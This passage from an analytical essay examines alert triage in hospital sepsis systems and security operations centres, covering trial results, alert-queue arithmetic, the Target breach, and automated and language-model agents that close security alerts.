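The result is compatible with the same model's poor accuracy at Michigan because the two studies measured different things. An alert that identifies few patients whom doctors would have missed can still get doctors to treat a suspected case 40 minutes sooner. Tarabichi told Contagion that the Michigan researchers had asked how well the model performs, whereas a hospital needs to know whether physicians do better with it. The emergency department's pharmacists also received the alerts and, according to Tarabichi, valued them most. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from pharmacists pressing for antibiotics, and a hospital that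 bought only the software might not see that part of the benefit.

The SCREEN trial, which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues published in 2024, was much larger, with 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. All the wards began with silent alerts and switched to visible ones in a random order. With visible alerts, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 23). In the 12 hours after an alert, staff tested lactate 30 per cent more often and ordered fluids about twice as often.

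This is the best evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives, but the alert used qSOFA, a rule that counts fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state, rather than a machine-learning score. Any nurse can check those signs at the bedside within a minute, so staff did not have to trust a hidden calculation. The trial's design also meant that patients with visible alerts entered it later, on average, than those without, so the researchers had to adjust for other changes over the same period, including the COVID-19 pandemic.

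Al-Juhani and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis warnings in emergency departments, most of which only analysed past records. One was a randomised trial in a single department in Thailand, where 68 per cent of patients received antibiotics within an hour of triage with the alert, compared with 60 per cent under standard care. The reviewers concluded that the evidence that the warnings improve patient outcomes remains inconsistent.

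### Comparing hospitals before and after

Most hospitals switch on an alert for everyone at once, so researchers have to compare patients from before and after. Boussina and colleagues made this comparison for COMPOSER, the San Diego model, with 6,217 septic patients. After the two emergency departments began using it, the death rate among septic patients was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), and the share who received the full standard treatment package was 5 percentage points higher.

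Before-and-after comparisons can mislead if the alert changes who counts as septic. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two children's emergency departments where an alert prompted the nurse to call a "sepsis huddle" with colleagues. Before the alert was introduced, 45 of 741 children with sepsis died within 30 days (6.1 per cent). Afterwards, 52 of 1,114 did (4.7 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance.

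The share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis rose from 0.28 to 0.34 per cent over the same period. If staff had begun to recognise milder cases, the death rate among children with sepsis would have fallen even if no child's outcome had changed. Treatment times are less open to this objection, though milder cases could affect them too. Children received fluids 16.7 minutes sooner after the change. They received antibiotics at 102 minutes instead of 112, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

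*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compares inpatient stays in one health system before and after clinicians could see the score from Epic's model. It covers 86,884 stays before the score became visible in August 2024 and 14,254 in the four months after. The researchers trained statistical models on the earlier patients, used them to predict what would have happened to the later ones without the score, and compared those predictions with the actual results.

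| Outcome | Expected without the score | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Long hospital stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Received antibiotics | 47.04% | 43.52% |

The fall in deaths is too large to attribute to the model with any confidence, although the researchers credit it with a net clinical benefit. Deaths among all inpatients were a third lower than expected. Sepsis accounts for about one in three hospital deaths, according to AgileMD, so the model would have had to prevent nearly all sepsis deaths. Something else had probably changed too, such as the mix of patients, other aspects of care or the season. The earlier period included a whole winter, while the later one ran only from late August to late December.

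In August 2024 the San Diego hospitals added a large language model to COMPOSER that reads clinical notes when the original model is uncertain. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) compares 2,539 alerts from the 20 months before the change with 1,978 from the eight months after it. The share that clinicians answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30 per cent to 18–22 per cent. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

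The researchers reasonably treat the drop in "no infection" answers as a sign of a more useful alert, but there are other possible explanations. The language model reads clinicians' notes, which may already mention a possible infection, so label leakage could account for part of the drop. Clinicians might also have become more willing to accept the software's alerts. Distinguishing these explanations would require an independent judgement of which patients were infected.

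The workload may also have grown. The totals work out to about 127 alerts a month before the change and 247 after it. At the reported rates, clinicians answered "no infection suspected" roughly 30 to 40 times a month before the change and 45 to 55 times after it, so the number of these answers seems to have risen even though their share fell.

### Whether clinicians defer to the score

There is little direct evidence that doctors give antibiotics just because a sepsis alert fired, or that they stop looking for sepsis when no alert fires.

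If alerts often led to automatic treatment, antibiotic use should rise when they become visible. In Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues found that antibiotics came sooner, but the two groups did not differ in how often they received them. Antibiotic use fell in the before-and-after study of Epic's model, although that study has the weaknesses already described. Neither result rules out deference in individual cases, because an alert could lead to needless antibiotics for one patient while a low score keeps another from getting them. The TREWS developers named over-prescription as a possible harm and said they had no good way to measure it.

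The clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed said that an alert might make them consider another diagnosis, but that they followed their own judgement when they disagreed with it. These are self-reports, and people who rely too heavily on an aid may not notice that they do. Several were less confident about their colleagues. One expected many people to do whatever a tool recommended and stop assessing patients, and added, "I've seen it happen". Some also worried that regulators might use such systems to standardise care, so that doctors would have to treat a patient even if they disagreed with the alert.

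Experiments outside sepsis suggest that the worry is realistic. Edelson and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time on their own, but their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately biased. However, they had no patients to examine, and the TREWS clinicians said they relied on bedside examination.

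A study at Stanford came closer to testing whether care follows the score itself. The hospital raised an alert when Epic's general deterioration score reached 65. Patients just below and just above that threshold should be almost equally ill, so a sharp difference in what happens to them is probably due to the alert. Edelson and colleagues report that patients who crossed the threshold seemed less likely to need an emergency response or intensive care. The alert apparently improved their care. This doesn't mean staff stopped using their own judgment, since the alert was supposed to bring them together to assess the patient.

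The clearest sign that a sepsis score directs care is the order in which staff see patients. Doctors and nurses in the emergency department told Henry and colleagues that TREWS helped them decide whom to see next, and a nurse said they tried to get flagged patients to a doctor "a little bit quicker". The doctor still makes an independent diagnosis, but moving one patient forward makes someone else wait longer, and this can happen before anyone has examined the person who waits.

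Reassurance is harder to study because staff have no alert to respond to. Edelson and colleagues warn that a tool which misses deteriorating patients may give staff a false sense of security, but they did not measure this. TREWS failed to flag 1,772 of the 9,805 patients with sepsis at the five hospitals. The published analyses compare flagged patients who received different responses, so they provide no evidence on whether doctors recognised sepsis in those 1,772 later than they would have without the software. A trial could test this by comparing septic patients whose scores stay below the threshold on wards with visible alerts and on wards with silent ones. If the patients on the wards with visible alerts received antibiotics later, the absence of an alert would be the likely reason.

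## Security alert queues longer than the working day

A security alert waits in a queue, unlike a sepsis alert. The queue can hold more alerts than the whole team could examine in a day, so its order may determine which ones a person ever sees.

Suppose an alert shows that one of a company's computers has tried to contact 200 others within a minute, as an intruder looking for a way in might do. In tier-1 triage, an analyst looks up the computer in the company's equipment list. If it is the machine that scans the company's network for weaknesses, the analyst closes the alert. If it is an accountant's laptop, the analyst checks which programs were running and whether the activity is continuing, then escalates the alert to a tier-2 analyst, who works out how far the attack has spread and may block the traffic or disable an account.

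Software often gives an alert a severity level before anyone looks at it, and some teams attach a deadline to each level. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed a manager whose team had 30 minutes to stop an attack at the highest of five priorities, and one hour, two hours, 24 hours and 48 hours at the lower ones. The team met these deadlines 87 per cent of the time. An analyst there with a top-priority and a bottom-priority alert waiting must start with the top-priority alert, whatever the other contains.

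Analysts also use their own knowledge to choose which alerts to handle. Of the 20 security practitioners surveyed in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 47 per cent said they processed alerts by severity, and 58 per cent said they relied on knowing what was normal on the network.

### 144 investigations for 1,000 alerts

A team can investigate every alert properly only if

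*N* × *t* ≤ *S*

where *N* is the number of alerts that arrive in a day, *t* is the number of minutes a proper investigation takes, and *S* is the number of minutes the staff have. If *N* × *t* is greater than *S*, analysts must leave some alerts unopened, give alerts less time than they need, or do some of both.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which four analysts took a median of 10 minutes per alert, though having to think aloud probably slowed them down. If a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day and each takes 10 minutes, investigating them all takes 10,000 minutes. A SOC with four analysts, each working six hours, has 1,440 minutes a day, enough to investigate 144 alerts.

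The team could spend those minutes in several ways:

| Approach | Full investigations | Alerts given only a quick look | Alerts never opened | Uninvestigated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work down from the top of the queue | 144 | 0 | 856 | 85.6% |
| Divide the time equally | 0 | 1,000 (86 seconds each) | 0 | 0% |
| Sort everything, then investigate the most suspicious | 94 | 906 (30 seconds each) | 0 | 0% |

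The uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts without a verdict, reflects the shortage of time only when the team works down the queue from the top. A team that divides its time equally among all alerts has a rate of zero, although each alert gets about a seventh of the time it needs. A manager could lower the rate by telling analysts to close alerts faster.

When analysts work from the top, the ranking determines which 856 alerts they do not reach, and their skill makes no difference to those alerts. An alert about a real intrusion has a 14 per cent chance of being among the 144 they examine if the ranking is no better than random. The chance rises to 29 per cent if the ranking reliably puts such alerts somewhere in the top half, and to 100 per cent if it reliably puts them in the top seventh.

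Hiring a fifth analyst would add only 36 investigations a day, and the team would need 28 analysts to cover all 1,000 alerts. Keeping the unopened alerts for later does not help either. After five days the backlog would be 4,280, almost 30 days' work for the team, and new alerts would still be arriving.

### 115 million alerts at a supercomputing centre

Companies seldom publish their alert records. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, obtained records from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre has more than 17,000 users, and its SOC has nine members. One network monitoring tool raised 115.6 million alerts over 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022. The SOC's other tools also raised alerts, which the researchers could not count.

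The tool raised about 135,000 alerts a day up to August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. In the later period an automatic system dealt with 45 per cent of them, mostly by blocking the sender, and left about 13,764 a day. If all nine staff had spent six hours a day only on these remaining alerts, they could have given 324 of them ten minutes each, or all of them 14 seconds each.

That comparison overstates the number of separate decisions, because analysts can deal with many alerts of one kind together. More than 2.5 million of the later alerts, for example, only recorded that the monitoring tool had failed to log something. The count also depends on how software groups events. When an outsider probed 200 machines, the tool raised a single alert. When the researchers listed each probed machine separately, the count for the later period rose from 14.4 million to 49.5 million.

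With help from two of the centre's analysts, the researchers worked out what had caused the alerts in the later period:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Legitimate activity that matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unexplained | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The unexplained alerts alone came to about 5,900 a day, 18 times what nine people could investigate at ten minutes per alert. They may include attacks that nobody has noticed. The records list the alerts the tool raised but not which ones an analyst opened, so they can't be used to calculate what share went uninvestigated.

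The 1,114 alerts behind the 0.01 per cent figure came from three attacks. One attack produced 1,101 of them and another produced 12. In the third, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which set off a single alert on a day with 24,921 alerts. The SOC caught it because staff had written a rule after an earlier case of the same kind. A SOC can therefore detect attacks well even when only a small share of its alerts are true, if the rule is specific enough for the alert to stand out.

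The attack with 1,101 alerts shows that a response can take hours even when the warning is obvious. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into a database through a username that had no password, which set off no alert. Two minutes later the captured server began scanning outside computers, 250 of them within five seconds, and the alerts started. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11, about three and a half hours after the first alert. The server had set off 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine on the network in four hours. The same attacker had also scanned the network on five days about a month earlier, but each scan had raised only one alert, too weak a signal to attract attention.

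Delays like this follow staff working hours. Yang and colleagues looked at about 90 attacks since 2002 for which the centre knew the hour. More of the attacks began outside working hours than during them, but staff discovered most of the attacks during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 in the morning. They discovered the most on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays. The SOC operates around the clock, but with fewer people at night.

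Analysts would have missed some attacks even if the queue had been short enough for them to open every alert. Of the 11 successful attacks during the four years, four raised no relevant alert from the network tool. Account owners noticed two of these, and other people or tools found the other two.

Commercial surveys offer weaker evidence about volume. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues quote a 2021 report by the market research firm Forrester, in which 51 per cent of 2,303 security staff felt that alerts overwhelmed their team and 55 per cent were not entirely confident in their ability to prioritise them. These figures describe how staff felt and do not show how many alerts went unopened. They also come from an industry in which many companies sell remedies for overload.

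### False alarms and benign triggers

*99% False Positives* takes its title from a lead analyst who told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99 per cent of the alarms his team generated were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". The researchers interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs and concluded that "false positive" covered two different things.

A false alarm is an alert with no security event behind it. One SOC had a customer that sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that an attacker can use to destroy records, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The analysts could not switch off the rule, even though it worked poorly.

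A benign trigger is an alert that correctly reports something the organisation has decided to accept. For instance, rules that look for outdated versions of Java raise many alerts at companies that knowingly run old versions. These alerts resemble the bedside alarms that correctly report a child's condition but need no action. Interviewees attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers. The Illinois data fit that account, since legitimate activity that matched a rule caused at least 49 per cent of alerts there.

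This distinction matters for Axelsson's base-rate argument about rare attacks. A more accurate detector would raise fewer false alarms, but it would still raise benign triggers, because it already detects those events correctly. An analyst can recognise a benign trigger only by knowing the organisation. One team spent time investigating a surge of unusual network traffic, then learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another analyst had to learn that a customer's network went quiet on Fridays because its staff, in a country such as the United Arab Emirates, did not work that day.

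Even the SOC may lack this knowledge. The most persistent "attacker" in the Illinois data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the blocking system.

Poorly designed detection rules add to the volume of alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that some designs gave analysts significantly more unnecessary work. These included rules that did not limit repeated alerts, did not separate successful attacks from failed ones, or looked for a general sign of malice instead of a specific one. Rule writers use general signs in the hope of catching more attacks, so some of the extra work results from seeking wider coverage.

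Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 analysts and managers, and their findings seem to contradict all this. Fifteen said that false positives were not a major issue for their SOC, though the paper's introduction says that none of the 18 considered them a major issue. The most common complaint was that staff could not see all the devices on the network they were supposed to protect.

Some of the disagreement is probably about words. A person who doesn't count benign triggers as false positives can say that false positives are rare and still have a long queue. Many interviewees also dealt with false positives by adjusting the rules, which they called tuning. One manager warned that he could eliminate every false positive, but he would then miss some real attacks. A team that has tuned its rules heavily may have a manageable queue because its software no longer reports the doubtful cases.

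The samples differ too. Most participants in Kokulu's study worked for SOCs inside the organisation they defended, while five of the seven SOCs in the Oxford study served outside customers. Internal staff can more easily find out whether an odd event has an innocent explanation. Neither study measured a queue, and both are too small to show how common the problem is.

### Playbooks and the safest answer

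Most SOCs give analysts a playbook, a written procedure for each kind of alert. SOCs that serve many customers depend on them most, because each customer wants its alerts handled differently and no analyst can know every network. In a small internal SOC, an unsure analyst can turn round and ask the manager; one such team worked in a space of about eight metres by six.

A playbook can support an analyst's judgement by reminding them what to check, but it can also replace that judgement. If the instructions are to escalate every high-severity alert about a server and close every low-severity alert about a laptop, an analyst who follows them exactly adds nothing to the severity level, and the person who wrote the playbook has already decided all of these cases. Whether a playbook replaces judgement depends on what its steps require. A step such as "find out who owns the machine and whether they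 expected this traffic" brings in information that the score does not contain.

Analysts at outsourced SOCs often cannot take that step. Alahmadi and colleagues found that customers limit which records they share, and that some government customers classify their network diagrams. An analyst may therefore have to judge an alert without ever seeing the network's layout, and with little to go on except the alert itself.

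Fear of blame has a similar effect. One engineer said that analysts at such SOCs were mostly afraid not to report alarms to the customer, so they reported a great many "to be on the safe side". An analyst who forwards every doubtful alert has formally decided to escalate each one, but has really left the customer to sort through them. Prescribers who click through every drug warning do the opposite, but the customer learns just as little from the analyst's response about which alerts are real.

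When managers judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, analysts have an incentive to finish quickly. Kokulu and colleagues found that half of the analysts who discussed performance measures considered them inefficient, compared with one in ten managers. Incident counts and average response times give a trivial alert the same weight as a serious one.

Vague alerts make it even harder to respond carefully. One analyst told the Oxford researchers that commercial tools often describe an alert in one sentence and keep the logic behind it secret. He said he had little respect for alarms that came without an explanation. Analysts had more confidence in alarms that combined several sources, especially when they had written the rules themselves.

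### Correct verdicts without correct reasons

Moosmann and colleagues tested whether analysts could explain their verdicts. In April 2025 they gave 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in German-speaking Europe six cases from that SOC's records. The analysts worked alone with their everyday tools and had 30 minutes, about five per case, to decide whether each alarm was true or false and write down why.

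| Case | Alarm | Correct verdicts out of 12 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own vulnerability scan | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted traffic | False | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection checks | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | True | 10 | 4 |

Of the 72 verdicts, 60 were correct (83 per cent). The analysts explained 57 of these, and the researchers judged that 22 explanations (39 per cent) gave the real cause. (The figures for the six cases add up to 23, not 22.) Some of the rejected answers just repeated the name of the alert, such as "Suspected Botnet". One analyst wrote that the action had been prevented, so it was OK.

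Analysts distinguished true alarms from false ones fairly well. They called the true alarms true in 19 of 24 answers (79 per cent) and the false alarms true in 5 of 48 (10 per cent).

But the analysts could have scored just as well with a much simpler method, calling an alarm true whenever a security tool had blocked or intercepted the activity and false otherwise. The tools had done so in three of the six cases: the contact with the attacker's server, the malicious script and the Wi-Fi transmissions. This method would have been wrong only about the Wi-Fi, for a score of five out of six, or 83 per cent. Nine analysts recognised the Wi-Fi case as harmless, so not all of them were using it. Still, a score of 83 per cent on these cases could come from either careful review or copying the tool.

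The explanations help to separate the two, though imperfectly. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed the developers' traffic, but only one understood why it was harmless, and some of the others confirmed that it had just felt normal. That instinct may come from real experience, but an intruder could exploit it by making an attack resemble the developers' usual activity. A verdict without a reason is also of little use to the colleague who takes over the case, or to the engineer who could rewrite the rule to stop the alert from recurring.

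A poor explanation doesn't prove poor judgement. People often recognise patterns they cannot put into words, and the researchers accept that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. Most analysts said they did not have enough time. The marking also involved some judgement, as the three researchers initially agreed on 82 per cent of their ratings. One case is doubtful because the paper classes the Windows connection checks as a false alarm, but a footnote calls them a true alarm on the grounds that the machine should never have produced such traffic. Excluding that case barely changes the overall result, with 51 of 60 verdicts correct (85 per cent).

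Many analysts complained that information was missing, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the equipment list, and they had not found it in five minutes. In the SOC that reads all 1,000 alerts, they would have had 86 seconds. Experience did not solve the problem, as an analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasons. The strongest performers compared several sources before deciding, which is the step analysts are most likely to skip when short of time.

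### The alerts at Target in 2013

Writers on alert fatigue often cite the theft of payment card data from the US retailer Target. Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014) gave the main public account of the alerts in Bloomberg Businessweek. They spoke to more than ten former Target employees and eight other people with knowledge of the attack, most of them unnamed, according to the Star Tribune. A US Senate committee's staff then compiled a timeline from press reports and expert analyses in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014).

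The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November 2013, apparently with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By 30 November they had installed software on most of Target's tills to copy customers' card details. That day they also installed a program to send the details out of the company. Target's $1.6 million detection system, made by the firm FireEye, raised an alert. It raised more when the attackers updated the program around midnight on 2 December. Target's antivirus software had also detected suspicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November.

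Target's security team in Bangalore saw the first FireEye alert and passed it to the security operations center in Minneapolis. According to Riley and colleagues, nothing happened after that. The stolen data began to leave the network on 2 December, and Target officials later testified that they learned of the breach only when the US Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December. The thieves took details of about 40 million cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

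The case is a poor example of a warning stuck at the bottom of a queue. A press article that the Slashdot user puddingebola quotes in *Target Ignored Signs of Data Breach* reports up to five alarms, each with FireEye's highest severity rating. Staff in Bangalore escalated the alert as intended. Whatever went wrong in Minneapolis happened despite the ranking, so a higher score could not have helped. The alerts' generic name, "malware.binary", identified a program as harmful but did not describe what it did, a weakness the Oxford interviewees would recognise.

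Target's account differs from Bloomberg's. A Target spokeswoman told Dark Reading, in *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, that a small amount of the attackers' activity had reached the security team, which evaluated it, acted on it and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". If so, the alerts should not count towards the rate of uninvestigated alerts, because the team investigated them and reached the wrong conclusion. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the team may not have evaluated them.

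It is unclear from these accounts who in Minneapolis looked at the alerts, how long they spent, or what they checked. The accounts also omit how many other alerts were waiting that weekend and what share of earlier FireEye alarms had been false, both of which are needed to blame alert fatigue. The Senate staff wrote only that the team could have mistaken the alert for a false positive if the system was sounding frequently. There is better evidence of alert volume for the breach at another retailer, Neiman Marcus. According to *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), the attackers there set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff ignored because they considered them false positives.

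It is also uncertain how much harm a prompt response would have prevented. Riley and colleagues wrote in Bloomberg Businessweek that it would have prevented the theft entirely, because by their account the first alerts came before any card data left the network. A response on 30 November could have stopped the data from leaving, but the attackers were already collecting card details at the tills, and staff would have had to trace the intrusion from one server to the rest of the network.

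FireEye's software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched that function off. Two security experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the software was known for mistaking legitimate data for malware and could halt a company's email and web traffic.

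## Software that closes alerts without a person

Closing an alert by mistake does not disrupt a company the way deleting the wrong file can, so staff may learn of the error only if they discover the attack some other way.

SOCs use several kinds of software to close alerts. The simplest is a rule an analyst can write in a minute, and the most elaborate is an agent that searches the records before giving a verdict.

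| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What a person still sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression rule | Alerts that match a written condition | Matching alerts closed or hidden | The rule itself, and the closed alerts if someone searches for them |
| Filtering classifier | Features of each alert | A score, with low-scoring alerts kept out of the queue | The alerts above the cut-off |
| Model trained on analysts' decisions | The alert and how analysts treated similar ones | A prediction of what an analyst would do | The remaining alerts with their scores, and perhaps a sample of the rest |
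| Language-model agent | The alert and any records the agent retrieves | A verdict with an explanation | Alerts judged malicious, and the explanations for the rest if someone opens them |

### Rules that suppress alerts

Suppose the machine that scans a company's network for weaknesses sets off 50 alerts a night, and an analyst closes them every morning without reading them. The analyst can write a rule that closes any alert of that type from that machine. The rule makes this habit a formal decision that colleagues can read and reverse. But it will still close the alerts if an intruder takes over the scanner.

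Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured this trade-off in a simulated network modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own. During a 12-hour warm-up, the software recorded which detection rules harmless activity triggered on which machines and accounts, and suppressed those combinations from then on. False alarms fell from 4,310 to 62 a day, while the share of attacks detected fell from 69 to 60 per cent.

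The tuned rules detected 85 per cent of attacks of the types that existed when Canale tuned them, but only 22 per cent of attacks of ten types added later. The main reason may be that nobody had written the detection rules with the later attacks in mind, rather than suppression.

Vendors write suppression rules too. In early 2026 Microsoft introduced rules that automatically handle some low-severity alerts in its Defender security product. *Microsoft Defender XDR now automatically tunes low-severity alerts* (Neowin, 2026) reports that administrators could review the rules and opt out from 25 January. The feature became generally available on 5 February (McCann, 2026, *Microsoft Rolls Out New Defender XDR Alert Tuning to Ease SOC Fatigue*). If administrators missed those eleven days, their organisation had delegated some of its triage without anyone there deciding to.

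### Classifiers that filter the queue

A classifier calculates a score from features such as the type of alert, how often it has fired and which machine it concerns. Alerts below a cut-off never enter the queue. The classifier must be fast because it has to score every alert as it arrives. Inam, Oliver and colleagues (2025) developed the filter in *Carbon Filter* because tracing the history behind each alert takes too long for the systems most companies use.

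A learned filter can be worse than none. *CT0* (2026) describes a test on 1.59 million alerts from simulated networks, which the researchers combined into 47,064 groups. The test assumed that analysts could review about a quarter of the groups. The model's selection included only 6.0 per cent of the groups linked to attacks, compared with 42.4 per cent for a simple ranking by number of alerts and about 25 per cent for random selection. The model had only the alerts' signatures and rough counts as input, but a SOC that installed it would have hidden most of the attacks from its analysts.

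High accuracy figures don't rule out such a failure. The security company Rapid7 (2025) reports a "99.93% benign alert closure rate" for its triage software. If this means that 99.93 per cent of the alerts the software closes are harmless, a million closures would include 700 alerts about real threats. If there were 1,000 such alerts to begin with, the software would have closed 70 per cent of them. If the figure means that the software closes 99.93 per cent of harmless alerts, it doesn't measure how many alerts about real threats the software closes.

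### AACT and analysts' past decisions

The security company Sophos monitors networks for many customers. Its analysts either add an alert to an investigation, which they send to the customer with advice, or close it as harmless. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a model that predicts which the analyst would do.

Suppose an alert reports an unfamiliar login by an accountant. The software looks up how often analysts investigated this type of alert at this customer over the past day, week and month:

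investigation rate = alerts investigated / alerts on which analysts made a decision

If analysts triaged 200 such alerts in a month and investigated four, the rate is 2 per cent. The software calculates the same rate across all customers, and for all alerts involving the accountant or the accountant's computer. It also checks how long ago this type of alert last appeared and adds a few facts about the alert itself, such as which stage of an attack it would indicate.

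The model combines these inputs into a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that an analyst would investigate. If the score is below a threshold, the software closes the alert. Otherwise the alert goes to an analyst with the score and the main reasons for it. The investigation rate at that customer influences the score most, so the software largely repeats what analysts did with similar alerts rather than examining the login as an analyst would.

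Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61 per cent of them. It wrongly closed 1.36 per cent of the alerts that needed investigation (its false-negative rate). In a separate set of 1.2 million alerts, Sophos's analysts investigated about 162,000. At the same rate, AACT would have wrongly closed roughly 2,200 of those. Turcotte and colleagues report fewer than one error a week per customer, and found that in all but two cases the same incident set off another alert that the model classified correctly.

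### Learning from careless closures

A model trained on analysts' decisions also learns their mistakes. Suppose tired analysts close 500 alerts of one type at a glance, and ten of those alerts concern real attacks. Because the analysts investigated none of them, the model starts closing that type of alert itself. Analysts no longer see these alerts, so they make no new decisions that could correct the model.

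Turcotte and colleagues took two steps to prevent this. They excluded the alerts that AACT had closed from the data used to train it, so that it would not learn from its own output. This removed 728,834 of the 1.2 million alerts and distorted the data, because analysts had investigated 34 per cent of the remaining alerts but only 13 per cent of the full set. The software therefore also sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would have closed, including some of every type.

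Without that sample, the software could treat an alert type as harmless only because analysts had not reviewed it. If analysts made no decisions about an alert type during the period, the software sets that type's investigation rate to zero, the same value it gives a type that analysts always close. The model can partly distinguish the two cases by the time since the alert type last appeared.

The sample provides new decisions, but analysts may make them just as carelessly. If it contains 20 real attacks and analysts recognise ten, the SOC will record ten mistakes by the model instead of 20. The rate of 1.36 per cent therefore measures how often analysts disagreed with the model. In the test by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts judged about one in five true alarms to be false.

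AACT completely missed two incidents, both because of mislabelling by analysts. Turcotte and colleagues say customers report most labelling mistakes in time for staff to correct them before the next round of training. But customers receive the investigations and not the closed alerts, so they are probably better at spotting false alarms than missed attacks. The researchers suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to decisions that several analysts agree on. Agreement would help less if those analysts had all picked up the same habit.

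### Agents that investigate before they close

A language-model agent can search for new evidence about an alert instead of relying on how analysts treated similar ones. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts automatically when a supported alert arrives. According to Microsoft's documentation, it resolves alerts that it classifies as false positives. If it classifies an alert as malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst.

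Analysts can read the agent's explanation and the steps it took, and change its verdict. They can also teach it to treat similar cases differently in future, but so far only for alerts about reported emails. The agent doesn't examine alerts that a suppression rule has already resolved, so Microsoft tells customers to turn off such rules for any alerts they want the agent to handle.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test of how well agents investigate alerts. It replays recorded activity from a simulated company network under attack. An agent receives one alert, searches the surrounding records, and dismisses or escalates the alert. The main sample contains 1,247 alerts from four days, of which 225 relate to the attack.

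The researchers compared five common designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The simplest, which ran up to three searches and then answered, had the best result, missing 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts. A design that took a majority vote of three investigations missed 54.2 per cent, and one that wrote questions to check its answer and then revised it missed 70.2 per cent.

Many of these errors followed a search that found nothing. For example, an agent investigating an alert about a request for a hidden web page might look for related activity in the wrong ten minutes, find no records, and conclude that the request was an isolated event. One design that searched step by step dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one search returned records. Part of the difference could be because attacks that leave few traces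 may be harder to recognise.

Most alerts are harmless, so dismissing one after an empty search usually looks like good judgement. Across the five designs, agents dismissed alerts this way 1,148 times and were right 937 times. The other 211 dismissals made up more than a third of all missed attack alerts.

Asking an agent to check its own work made it less accurate. The design in which the agent reviewed its first answer corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct answers into wrong ones. The design with checking questions corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132. In most of the first design's changes, the agent had only reinterpreted the evidence it already had.

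### Stronger evidence for dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that requires more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. A second agent receives the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and checks for contradictions or gaps. A third agent makes the decision. It can close the alert only if there is positive evidence of harmless activity or the search has been thorough enough, and it can order another search.

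AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1 per cent) and escalated only 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. In total, it escalated 18.4 per cent of all alerts. Attack alerts made up 18.0 per cent of the sample, so the five earlier designs, which escalated only 8.5 to 14.0 per cent of alerts, were bound to miss some attacks.

The 3.1 per cent figure is based almost entirely on one kind of attack. All but five of the attack alerts came from an intruder scanning a website, and AIDA missed four of those five. It did better in a second simulated scenario with more varied attacks, missing one attack alert in 20.

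It is also not entirely clear why AIDA did better. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent alone missed four of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. The challenge and the final judgement reduced false alarms but caught no more attacks overall. The researchers had refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same simulated network, which may account for some of its advantage. AIDA searched more before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, as its rules were meant to ensure, but nobody tested those rules separately.

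GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is far behind current models, so a SOC should not expect the same miss rates today. A small open model, Qwen3.5 9B, matched GPT-4.1's score with AIDA on the subset, while an older model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, missed nine attack alerts in ten.

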